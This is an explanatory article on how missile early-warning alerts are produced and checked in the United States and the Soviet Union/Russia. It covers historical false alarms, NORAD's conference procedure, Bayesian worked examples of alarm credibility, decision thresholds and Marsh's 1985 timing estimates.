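# Plausibility checks on automated attack warnings in early warning and missile defence

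## How an attack warning is produced and who checks it

An early-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that detects missiles or aircraft heading for a country and reports them to the people who must decide how to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first large ones during the Cold War to gain minutes of warning before a nuclear attack, and the United States and Russia still run their successors. Warships and air-defence batteries have smaller systems that detect nearby aircraft and missiles.

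Every automated attack warning system occasionally reports an attack that is not happening, so someone has to decide whether to believe the report. A plausibility check helps them decide by testing the machine's report against knowledge that does not come from the report itself. For example, an officer might telephone a radar station and hear that its crew has detected nothing. Looking longer at the same screen helps little, because a faulty computer will keep displaying the same fault.

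### From the sensor to the duty officer

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), divides the American system into sensors that detect a launch, computers and communication links that analyse and distribute the data, and command posts where officers judge what the data mean. The division still holds. Satellites detect the infrared radiation of a burning rocket motor within minutes of lift-off. Once the missile is coasting, ground-based radars track it. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists radar sites in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom.

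When a satellite detects a bright new source of heat, the signal goes to a control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. According to Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a US Space Force squadron there is responsible for analysing, validating and passing on the data. As part of this work, the squadron compares the source with the infrared signatures of earlier missiles. If they are similar enough, it sends a report to NORAD, the joint United States and Canadian command that assesses whether North America is under attack. The report includes an attack classification, the computer's label for the event, such as "missile launch".

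US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, set out this sequence in an instruction of 2011, SI 534-16. It released a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act, and newer procedures may since have replaced it. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, quotes its definitions of three warning roles:

- Detection means picking out an event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, from a background of known satellites and of noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference.
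- Discrimination means working out, from features such as location and direction, whether the event threatens American interests.
- Notification means sending the result to the command centres: who, what, when and where.

A false alarm, meaning a report of an attack that is not happening, can start in any of the three. Glare may be mistaken for a rocket flame, or a research rocket for a weapon. A correct finding may also become a false message when it is sent, as in June 1980, when a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment inserted reports of missiles that no sensor had detected. In its instruction, Strategic Command treats the rate of anomalous reports as something to adjust and states that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

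### Why fewer false alarms mean more missed attacks

Some launches give a faint signal and some harmless events give a strong one, so no signal level separates the two cleanly. Somebody must still choose the level at which the machine raises the alarm. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) includes "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" among decisions of this type and illustrates the problem with breast-cancer screening. If radiologists act whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5 per cent, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2 per cent would find 95 of every 100 cancers but would wrongly alarm 50 of every 100 healthy women.

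A more sensitive missile warning system reports glare and aurora as attacks more often. A less sensitive one produces more missed attacks, meaning real attacks that the machine fails to report or that people dismiss after it reports them. Only better evidence reduces both errors at once. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues point out in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that users can easily move a detector's threshold but can do little about its quality.

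Hart and Goldwater called the balance "a continuing problem". Because the satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss nothing, officers spent a good deal of time on harmless events. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 on detections that might have threatened North America, and none of them involved an actual attack.

Commanders can also balance speed against false reports differently for different uses. Strategic warning may lead to nuclear war, and SI 534-16 requires it to be unambiguous as well as timely. Hayes finds this unrealistic because information in a crisis is normally degraded. Theatre warning, which alerts forces in one region to shorter-range missiles, follows a policy that commanders call "assured" warning. Flight times are short, so they want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. This is reasonable where a false alarm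 only sends troops to shelter.

Frequent false alarms are a risk because people stop listening to a machine that is often wrong. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes an attack on an American warship off Bahrain in 1987. Someone had switched off the audible alarm on the ship's radar-detection equipment because the frequent beeps bothered him. The operator was looking away when the display signalled an approaching Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

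### Four questions

Most of the checks an officer can make on a warning address one of four questions: do other sensors confirm it, does the reported activity look like an attack, does an attack make sense now, and is the machine reliable?

Agreement between sensors is most convincing when they detect different physical effects, because whatever deceives one is then less likely to deceive the other. Glare can look like a rocket flame to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. Under the American rule of dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor, usually infrared and radar, should confirm a launch. Space Operations Command states that its satellites' warnings "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning".

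An officer also knows roughly what an attack would look like. Hart and Goldwater explained that if the Soviet Union had fired missiles from submarines and land together, satellites should have detected both shortly after launch. Coastal radars should then have picked up the submarine missiles within minutes, and northern radars the land-based ones several minutes later. Reports in a different order, or numbers that change erratically, suggest a fault. The test assumes that an attacker will behave as the defender's planners expect.

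Judging whether an attack makes sense now depends on politics and on strategic intelligence, which is information on an adversary's intentions and preparations that analysts gather over hours, days or longer. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes intelligence as a further means of corroborating sensor data. Such knowledge can also count against a warning. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved an alarm in 1983 partly because he reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. Sometimes a launch schedule is enough, and SI 534-16 has a separate category for launches that the United States and Canada have planned in advance. A broken sensor cannot corrupt this kind of knowledge, but it is uncertain, and a government preparing a surprise attack would do its best to make everything look normal.

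The remaining check covers how often the machine fails, whether technicians have just altered it, and whether someone is running a test. NORAD spokesmen told the senators' inquiry that a computer or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. This estimate was an impression, because nobody had kept records before June 1980.

### Who asks them

Different people check different parts of an attack warning. The crew at a sensor site is best placed to judge whether its equipment is working and whether the signal resembles a missile, but it has little time to do so. The arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis notes that warning crews must identify and correctly characterise an attack before they report it up the chain of command, and a missile between Russia and the United States flies for less than half an hour.

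At NORAD, staff correlate reports from different sensors, add intelligence and recommend a conclusion. They also speak to people at the sensor sites to confirm what the automated displays show. NORAD's commander then decides whether the warning is valid and how likely it is that an attack on North America is in progress. This assessment goes to the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by emergency conference call.

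A president therefore hears a judgement that others have already formed and cannot inspect a radar. The president is left mostly to judge whether an attack makes sense and whether its reported size could justify a response. According to a 2015 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, no sensible head of state would order an immediate launch on a report of one or several missiles, and the remaining danger lies in a report of a massive attack, especially during a crisis.

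Much is therefore decided at lower levels of command. Researchers at Chatham House stress that duty officers can pass a warning up or defuse it, and that their choice may depend on how much they trust the system and how willing they think the adversary is to strike first. Hart and Goldwater wanted the officers who judge whether an attack is under way kept separate from those who would respond to it. The two tasks call for different considerations, and both would be done under extreme pressure.

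The Soviet chain was similar. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs it from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. An alarm from the early-warning system came with a grade, such as "a single target" or "a massive launch", and went to the General Staff's command centre, where the duty officer would validate it and call the political and military leaders together. Lower command centres may have had to evaluate an alarm before they passed it on. Podvig also thinks it possible that the system sent the gravest alarms to the General Staff automatically, before anyone had evaluated them.

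### On a ship or in a missile battery

The crew of a warship or an air-defence battery faces the same questions without most of this chain. The people who read the radar work beside the people who fire, and they may have only seconds. Their problem also differs from that of a nuclear-warning officer, who often has to ask whether the reported missiles exist at all. A ship's crew usually has a real aircraft on its radar and must decide what it is and what the pilot intends, so civil flight schedules, radio calls and the aircraft's course and height matter more than a second type of sensor. Neither firing nor waiting is a safe default, because a false alarm can end with an airliner shot down and a missed attack with the loss of the ship.

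Forces in a region also receive satellite warnings of ballistic missiles, which are checked after they are reported. Under SI 534-16, the unit that first detects a launch announces it immediately on a voice conference. A Missile Warning Center then works out which events were real, and gives listeners a worst case in the meantime. The unit must cancel its report if the event never happened. Failure by an operator to release a report of a real event counts as "mission failure". In peacetime the operator must take two separate actions to release a report, to guard against mistakes, but the site commander may reduce this to one during a crisis or war.

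### What launch on warning changes

The importance of the check depends on what a government plans to do in response to the warning. A bomber crew that starts its engines on a false alarm can shut them down, but a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch. Launch on warning means firing before enemy warheads land, based on sensor evidence alone, though some authors reserve the term for evidence from one kind of sensor. In American usage, launch under attack means firing before impact once two kinds of sensor both indicate an attack. In Russian usage, it can mean firing after the first detonations.

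The United States adopted a launch-under-attack posture in 1979, according to an article in War on the Rocks, out of concern that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy its Minuteman missiles and command posts before they could be used. William Odom, a military aide on the National Security Council staff, had advised against it, objecting in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019) that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the missiles was under way. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argues that the haste this posture requires may lead a president to respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real one.

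Safeguards against unauthorised use do not prevent a launch ordered because of a false alarm. American nuclear forces work under what Cortino and Murphy describe as an "always/never" requirement: they must always be able to carry out a president's order to launch, and must never launch without one. If a false alarm gets past everyone who should have questioned it and the president orders a launch, crews who obey meet both requirements, because the order is genuine even though the reason for it is mistaken.

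A state that waits for explosions before retaliating runs less of this risk. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders could respond to an alarm by issuing a preliminary command, which made a launch physically possible without ordering it, and then wait for nuclear detonations on Soviet territory. A false alarm would have become obvious within minutes, when nothing landed. A government that fires before impact doesn't have that evidence and has to rely on its officers' reading of the report. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed for nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, although Podvig doubts that this makes launch on warning the preferred option.

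## Combining a warning with the prior likelihood of attack

An officer reading an attack report has two other things to go on: how often such reports turn out to be wrong, and how likely an attack was before the report came in. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines them. In its odds form it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that a statement is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. The prior is the probability the officer assigns to an attack before considering the sensor report, and the prior odds are that probability expressed as odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if there is an attack than if there is none. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds of an attack given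 the evidence. A likelihood ratio above one raises the odds, a ratio below one lowers them, and a ratio of one leaves them unchanged.

In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe apply Bayes' rule to attack warnings. Their likelihood ratio is the probability that the system detects a real attack divided by the probability that it gives a false alarm. They set the detection probability to one, reasoning that most warning systems detect nearly every attack. The false-alarm probability alone then determines how much a warning should raise the estimated odds of an attack.

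### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system produces four serious false alarms in 18 months, a rate taken from the American alerts of 1979 and 1980, that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, and that a real attack would certainly set off the alarm. Four false alarms in 18 months is one every 137 days, so an alarm is 137 times more probable on a day with an attack than on a day without one. The prior odds of an attack on any particular day are about 1 to 365,000. Multiplying by 137 gives odds of roughly 1 to 2,700 that a given alarm is real. Almost every alarm is false, even though the system never misses an attack, because attacks are so much rarer than faults. Later experiments show that people often neglect the prior when they judge such cases.

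Suppose the same alarm sounds during a crisis, in a month when the chance of an attack is 1 in 10. If the risk is even across the month, the chance is about 1 in 300 per day. The sensors and display are the same, so the likelihood ratio is still 137 and only the prior has changed. The posterior odds are therefore 137 to 299, and the probability of an attack is about 0.31.

The officer then notices that the display shows only five missiles. Suppose a fault is 50 times more likely than an attack to produce this pattern, as Petrov's reasoning about small attacks would suggest. The odds of an attack then fall by a factor of 50, and the probability drops below 1 per cent. However, the factor of 50 is a judgement about the adversary, and nobody has measured it. An officer who thought an attack might open with a few missiles aimed at command posts might choose a factor of 5 instead and get a probability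 of about 8 per cent.

The fewer false alarms a system gives, the more believable each alarm is. If the system gave one serious false alarm every ten years, about 1 in 100 alarms in ordinary times would be real, while an alarm in the crisis month would have a 92 per cent chance of being real. The extra trust in a reliable system is justified, but it also makes a false alarm during a crisis harder to dismiss.

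The officer must also compare an alarm with others of the same grade. *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. A missile display conference is the first of three emergency calls on a missile warning. The second, the threat assessment conference, brings in senior officers but not the president, and was held either twice or not at all in each of those years. If the yearly chance of attack was 1 in 1,000, the chance that a given display conference in the busiest year concerned a real attack was about 1 in 255,000.

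### What a second sensor adds

If two sensors err independently, the officer can multiply the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn. Suppose a radar would confirm 90 per cent of the real attacks that satellites report, and would by coincidence appear to confirm 1 per cent of their false alarms. Its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 90. In the crisis month, that raises the probability of an attack from 31 to 98 per cent.

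If one faulty computer feeds both displays, the second repeats the first whether or not there is an attack. Its likelihood ratio is then one, and the officer learns nothing from it. Even if only one false alarm in ten comes from a fault common to both systems, the radar will appear to confirm about 11 per cent of false alarms instead of 1 per cent, and the likelihood ratio of its confirmation falls from 90 to about 8.

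| Evidence after the first alarm (illustrative) | Probability of attack, ordinary times | Probability of attack, crisis month |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.04% | 31% |
| Independent radar confirms | 3.3% | 98% |
| Radar confirms, but one false alarm in ten has a shared cause | 0.3% | 79% |
| Second display confirms from the same source | 0.04% | 31% |
| Independent radar detects nothing | 0.004% | 4% |

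The last row shows that silence is evidence too, provided that the radar is working and the missiles should already be within its range.

Montoya and Kemp point out in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* that a fault in electronics or software can look like a detection confirmed by several sensors, depending on where in the system it occurs. The training tape that caused the November 1979 alert simulated the information that officers would have used to confirm the launches. An officer therefore has to check that two reports come from separate sources before treating them as independent evidence, for instance by telephoning the radar site.

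Satellites and radar can together confirm that missiles are in flight, but as Montoya and Kemp note, they cannot show whether the warheads are armed. Russia has tested missiles from Dombarovsky, where it also keeps part of its silo-based force. A test or an accidental launch from there would produce much the same radar track as an attack, so the radar's likelihood ratio for attack against accident is close to one. Distinguishing an attack from a test or an accident requires other evidence, such as a test announcement or the number of missiles.

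### When the odds justify a response

A probability does not by itself tell a commander what to do. That also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of an attack after all the evidence, F the cost of responding to a false alarm and M the cost of failing to respond to a real attack. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Responding is the better choice when the second figure is larger, which happens when:

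p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is low for steps that do little harm and can be reversed. If missing an attack would be 999 times as bad as needlessly starting the engines of a bomber force, the crews should start them at any probability of attack above 0.1 per cent. The crisis alarm easily exceeds this threshold, even when it shows only five missiles. If launching missiles at a peaceful country would be 19 times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, the threshold for launch is 95 per cent.

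M is easy to overstate. It should include only the harm that a response would have prevented, and firing back does not stop warheads already on their way. By waiting, a government mainly loses the weapons that the attack destroys on the ground. Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos, with 10,000 runs for each attack plan, and assumed that no Russian missile would fail. About 205 American missiles survived an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 102 survived one that used every deployed Russian ballistic missile. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines. On these figures, M is small, and launching before impact would require near certainty that the attack is real. However, the simulation does not cover the command posts and communications that a president would need to order retaliation, which were part of the case for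 launch under attack in 1979.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, had derived the same threshold from the adversary's side. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, asked how strongly Soviet leaders would have to expect an American attack before they preferred to strike first. He called this probability the "critical risk" and wrote it as:

critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) / (value of no war − value of being struck first)

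The numerator, F in the formula above, is the loss from striking when no attack was coming. The denominator is F plus M, where M is the extra loss from being struck first instead of striking. Ellsberg worried that vulnerable American forces would make a first strike so advantageous that the critical risk became low. Soviet leaders might then think it rational to strike on the kind of ambiguous warning that every system occasionally produces. He favoured submarines and hardened or mobile missiles, which are hard to destroy but add little to a country's own ability to strike first. Exposed missiles in Europe would have had the opposite effect. One side's choice of weapons can therefore determine how much evidence the other side demands before acting on an alarm.

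The same arithmetic gives the value of waiting for more evidence. If a commander thinks a missed attack is four times as bad as a false response, the threshold for responding is 20 per cent. The crisis alarm, at 31 per cent, would then justify an immediate response even though it is probably false. If a false response counts as a loss of 1 unit, responding at once has an expected loss of 0.69 units. Waiting for the independent radar and following its report has an expected loss of 0.13, nearly all of it from the one real attack in ten that the radar misses. Waiting therefore reduces the expected loss by about 0.55 units, before accounting for the risk that it takes too long. In this example, waiting is still better unless a real attack would have about an even chance of destroying the ability to respond during the delay.

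More evidence has value only if it could change the decision. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived one probability below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. For the commander in the example, the corresponding figures are about 0.3 and 71 per cent. After an alarm in ordinary times, the probability of attack is 0.04 per cent, which is below the lower figure, so even radar confirmation would not raise it to the threshold for responding. Calculating these figures requires both of the radar's error rates. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) sets out the general requirement that analysts include both false positives and missed signals when they judge what a piece of information is worth.

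Standley and colleagues also consider the scale of the attack. They conclude that no achievable false-alarm rate could justify launch on warning if the retaliation might be of any size, and that acting on a warning makes sense only when the sensors put an upper limit on the expected deaths. Their example is a confirmed report of ten missiles that could each kill at most a million people. But if the reasoning about small attacks is right, a report of ten missiles is also more likely to be a fault than a report of a thousand, so the report that limits the possible deaths also lowers the odds that the attack is real.

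### Paté-Cornell's warning models

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, has developed these ideas furthest for military warning. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four American launch policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each, they calculated the probability of an accidental nuclear strike and the probability that the United States would be unable to respond because the warning and command network had failed or the attack had destroyed part of its forces. They thus treated the choice of launch policy as a trade-off between two errors, much like the choice of an alarm threshold.

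Her later *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* considers how likely an officer should think an attack is after receiving a warning signal. It defines probability as a degree of belief, so an officer can assign one to an event that has never happened. It acknowledges that the resulting figures may be "fuzzy" because they rest on so little evidence, and considers how a decision-maker should treat uncertainty about the probabilities themselves when the risks include an accidental nuclear attack.

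*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) describes a fuller procedure for an intelligence analyst who must decide when to alert a superior. The analyst begins with probabilities for the adversary's intentions and capabilities. As each signal arrives, the analyst updates these and the probability that the attack has reached a given stage, then projects the crisis forward in time. Finally, the analyst compares the expected loss from alerting now with the expected loss from alerting later, taking into account the time needed to respond. If alerting later has the lower expected loss, the analyst waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation.

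The model also accounts for unreliable and overlapping sources. The analyst gives each source a credibility and revises it as reports come in, so a new report from a source can change the weight of all its earlier ones. The analyst treats sources that depend on each other as one. This avoids multiplying the odds twice for one fault, but only if the analyst knows about the connection. When a report's origin is unknown, the analyst may have to assume that it comes from a separate source, an assumption Blum and Paté-Cornell call possibly dubious.

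Blum and Paté-Cornell tried the model on the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. American listeners lost track of the Japanese carriers' radio signals after 26 November, and naval intelligence concluded that the ships were still in home waters. In the model, each further half-day of silence is a new piece of evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the probability of silence at 0.8 if the carriers were at home or in the open Pacific, and 0.2 if they were near the Japanese-held Mandate Islands, where heavy radio traffic was normal. One silent half-day therefore favours the open ocean over the islands by a likelihood ratio of four. They also allowed for the chance that both American listening stations had failed, in which case silence would carry no information.

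The probability of an attack on Hawaii stayed low. Even on 6 December, the model gave only a 2.5 per cent chance of one within a week. It nevertheless favoured an alert for Hawaii on 2 December, because Blum and Paté-Cornell set the cost of an alert at a hundred-thousandth of the cost of an attack on an unprepared fleet, which puts the action threshold at a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

They acknowledge that they had to supply these costs themselves, since no document recorded what American commanders thought, and that the result depends heavily on them. The model also assumes that the attack will come sooner or later, so that "no alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature". This limits what the example can teach about missile warning. The assumption was reasonable in late 1941, when commanders considered war with Japan inevitable, but an officer watching for nuclear missiles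 is usually looking at a report of an attack that will never come. The 1941 response, sending ships to sea, could also be reversed.

### Where the numbers come from

Anyone who applies Bayes' rule to nuclear warning has to justify the prior, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack from which to calculate one. Lundgren argues in *What Are the Odds* (2013) that this lack of data is a reason to use Bayesian methods, because classical statistics are "woefully inadequate" with so few cases. Hellman proposes estimating the yearly risk of a full-scale nuclear war only to the nearest power of ten, and considers 10 per cent a year almost surely too high. At a constant 10 per cent, the world would have had less than a 1 in 500 chance of avoiding such a war for 60 years. He argues that even estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude can be useful.

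The prior likelihood of attack is hard to estimate from historical frequencies. Standley and colleagues used records of wars between states from 1816 to 2007 to estimate an 8.8 per cent yearly chance of an attack on NATO. This is 88 times the figure in the worked example, and it would mean that about 3 per cent of alarms in ordinary times were real. But almost all of the recorded wars were conventional, and many were fought before nuclear weapons existed, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone would launch nuclear missiles at a country able to retaliate.

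This uncertainty matters little in ordinary times and much more in the crisis month. In ordinary times, a yearly risk of 1 in 100 gives the alarm about a 1 in 270 chance of being real, and a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 gives it about a 1 in 27,000 chance. Both are far below any threshold for launching missiles. In the crisis month, an officer who puts the chance of attack at 1 in 100 should give the alarm about a 4 per cent chance of being real, while one who puts it at 1 in 2 should give it about 70 per cent. Bayes' rule is therefore most dependable when the plausibility check is easiest, and in a crisis its result mostly reflects the officer's own opinion of the adversary. To use the rule, officers must still state that opinion, so colleagues can dispute it.

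Intelligence can also be counted twice. Barrett and colleagues describe strategic intelligence as "somewhat similar" to a Bayesian prior, which officers combine with satellite and radar data. They quote the nuclear-command scholar Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Under that rule, the tension of the crisis month plus one satellite alarm would have produced high confidence, whereas the same evidence gives 31 per cent in the worked example. If the officer first uses intelligence to raise the prior and then counts it again as though it were an independent radar, the result rises to 98 per cent. The two kinds of evidence may also share a cause. A large missile exercise could both alarm intelligence analysts and produce real launches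 for the satellites to detect.

The confidence figure that a machine reports needs similar caution, because it normally covers only the errors that its designers modelled. Suppose that a display gives a one in a million chance that noise would produce the pattern on a given day. If noise were the only source of false alarms, an attack would be 73 per cent likely even in ordinary times. But if an unforeseen fault could produce the same pattern on one day in 1,000, the likelihood ratio falls from a million to about a thousand, and the probability of an attack falls to 0.3 per cent. Improving the noise filter would then make almost no difference, because the fault would cause nearly all the false alarms.

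The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) similarly warns that quantitative risk analysis in general can contain large uncertainties and depend heavily on its assumptions. An officer's best protection is to take the false-alarm rate from the system's operating record, not its specification. The worked example counts the four alarms that occurred, whatever their cause, so it includes kinds of failure that no designer had listed. A new or heavily altered system has no such record, so its stated confidence deserves less weight until it has one.

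## Confirmation by a second sensor, and the minutes it takes

In the worked example, confirmation from an independent radar raised the probability of an attack in the crisis month from 31 to 98 per cent. Officers have to wait several minutes for that confirmation, because a missile on the far side of the world starts out below the radar's horizon. Meanwhile, they make quicker checks by telephone and against records of satellites, solar activity and planned tests.

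The most detailed public accounts of the American procedure date from the 1980s. Hart and Goldwater outlined it in 1980. In a 1985 master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh estimated how long each step takes. SI 534-16 shows parts of the procedure as it stood in 2011.

### The first checks

According to Marsh, satellite data produced a "quick look" report of a possible launch within 30 seconds. A fuller report followed within another minute and a half, giving the probable launch point and direction. The computers then took about half a minute to classify the event as a threat or not.

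After a detection, four offices inside Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground command post in Colorado, helped assess it. The Missile Warning Center telephoned the sensor sites to ask whether they had detected a launch. The Space Center checked whether the object was one of more than 4,000 already known to be in space. The Solar Center reported any solar activity, and the Intelligence Center provided any relevant information, such as the date of a Soviet missile test. NORAD's commander considered their reports together.

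The telephone call is a good test for faults in the computers and lines between a site and NORAD, because it bypasses them. If the crew at the site had nothing on their screens, NORAD's operators looked for a fault in their own equipment. The call is much less useful when the sensor itself is wrong. In October 1979, a radar on the Oregon coast detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false launch report. A catalogue of objects in space is more useful than a call for catching that kind of error.

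Even when NORAD had advance notice of a test, it treated the launch as unknown until the predicted impact point, usually in the ocean, showed that it was harmless. This gave some protection against an attack disguised as a test.

Satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate command post in Maryland. The northern radars, which would confirm an attack by land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD. The other three posts received NORAD's analysis of that data and had no separate display to check it against.

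### Three conferences

A duty officer at any of the four posts could call a missile display conference, in which the duty officers compared their information while NORAD contacted the sensor site. Marsh allowed about two minutes for this if nothing conflicted. NORAD's commander ended the conference by judging whether the data showed a threat to North America.

If the site confirmed what NORAD had on its displays, the commander called a threat assessment conference. Senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined to determine the nature of the threat and order first steps to protect American forces, such as preparing bombers for take-off. The evidence could still be ambiguous at this stage. NORAD's commander called one of these conferences in March 1980 because the forecast of where one of four Soviet missiles fired in troop training might land was unusual.

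Marsh wrote that by 1985 NORAD would probably stop and look for a fault if the site did not confirm the launch. There were no threat assessment conferences from 1981 to 1983, although display conferences became more frequent. She attributed the long rise in display conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Because the number of conferences depends partly on these criteria, it is an imperfect measure of how often the sensors err.

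The last step was a missile attack conference, which added the president and all remaining senior officials. None had taken place when Marsh wrote. In her account, NORAD's commander reported low confidence when a site had confirmed the launch but only one kind of sensor had detected it, and high confidence when a second kind had also detected it. High confidence led to a missile attack conference, but in her timeline the commander could also bring in the president with low confidence if the radars were slow to report.

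Other descriptions contain similar exceptions. In 1977, a medium assessment from NORAD was enough to turn a threat assessment conference into a missile attack conference. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), by an Air Force officer, states that nothing significant happens until a second source verifies the satellites' report, "except in cases of early, substantial single-source evidence". It does not explain how much evidence counts as substantial.

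The official criteria remain secret. The emergency procedures of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) have separate headings for "system confidence" and the confidence assessed by NORAD's commander, but the released copy omits the text under both. The headings suggest that officers reported the two separately. That would be a useful safeguard, because everyone on the call could tell when the commander doubted the system.

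The names of the conferences have since changed. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses refers to a National Event Conference and a National Threat Conference. In *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*, DeGering (2016) describes the National Event Conference as a Pentagon-managed call that connects government agencies and military commands during any urgent national event, including a cyber attack. How these two conferences correspond to the older three is not public. NORAD's commander still had to give a formal assessment to the American president and the Canadian prime minister.

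### What infrared and radar each detect

A long-range missile burns its motors for the first few minutes of flight. When they stop, it is about 200 kilometres up and travelling at about 7 kilometres per second. Infrared satellites more than 35,000 kilometres above the Earth can detect the hot exhaust almost anywhere, but only while the motors are burning. The warheads then coast for about 1,000 seconds, climbing to roughly 1,000 kilometres before they fall.

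A radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes, so it can detect a cold warhead as easily as a hot rocket. It needs a clear line of sight, which the curve of the Earth blocks until the missile has climbed high enough or come close enough. A computer can then calculate the missile's path, launch point and impact point from a series of radar positions for the object.

The two methods produce different errors. Sunlight and aurora can cause false readings in an infrared sensor, while satellites and debris can cause them in a radar. The second sensor confirms the first only if both also place the launch and the impact in roughly the same spots. Marsh warned that if they disagreed about where a missile came from, the display might show two launches when there had been one. Debris could make four or five missiles look like 30. Two sensors can therefore confirm a launch more firmly than the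 number of missiles, which is one of the main clues to whether a reported attack is plausible.

Marsh also calculated how often both kinds of sensor might raise a false alarm together. She assumed one serious false alarm a year, arriving at random, and asked how often a second would begin within 27 minutes of the first. The two would then overlap for at least three minutes of a missile's 30-minute flight, long enough to launch a response. The chance is 27 minutes divided by the minutes in a year, so this should happen about once in 19,500 years. If one sensor were enough, a president might have to decide every year whether to launch.

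This figure leaves out faults that affect both displays, like the training tape of November 1979. Such faults are a much more likely cause of a double false alarm than two unrelated errors in the same half-hour.

Neither sensor can show what a warhead contains or why someone launched it, so "high confidence" means only confidence that a missile is coming. Marsh thought a single missile reported with high confidence would put the president in an extremely difficult position.

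A missing confirmation can also mislead. In the 2011 instruction, Strategic Command rates a type of sensor "green" when it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area, "yellow" when it covers at least 25 per cent and "red" below that. Radar coverage may therefore be rated green while up to a quarter of the area has none. If a satellite reports a launch from the uncovered part, the lack of a radar detection is not evidence that the report is false.

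### How many minutes remain

Marsh assumed that a Soviet land-based missile would take 30 minutes to reach the United States and that one fired from a submarine about 1,000 miles offshore would take 12. The second sensor would detect a missile 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch, depending on its path. NORAD's commander would need 30 seconds to state a level of confidence. Sending the order and launching American missiles would take at least three minutes, or six if people reacted with what she called "shock, confusion, dismay, denial".

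| Stage (Marsh, 1985) | Minutes left, land-based missile | Minutes left, submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | 28 | 10 |
| Computers label the event a threat | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Second sensor detects it | 20.5 to 24.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
| NORAD states its confidence | 20 to 24 | 2 to 6 |
| President's time, if launching takes 3 minutes | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |
| President's time, if launching takes 6 minutes | 14 to 18 | 0 |

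The table follows the intervals in Marsh's timeline. Her summary gives somewhat longer times for the land-based missile at the second detection and at NORAD's assessment, which do not fit those intervals.

The estimates are optimistic in other ways. Marsh assumed the sensors would detect the launch promptly, the computers would be reliable and communications would work until the missiles landed. Her three-minute launch time allows for no equipment failures or crew mistakes. When she added the time the conferences would take, the president lost roughly another half-minute.

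Waiting for the second sensor only slightly shortens the time a president has to decide on a response to land-based missiles, from about 20.5 minutes with satellites alone to 17.5 with the slowest radar confirmation. But the same wait could use up all the time available if the missile came from a submarine. A missile on a low, flat path would stay below the radar's horizon for longer, and one fired from 500 miles away instead of 1,000 would leave no time to decide. Marsh expected any president with peaceful intentions to wait anyway.

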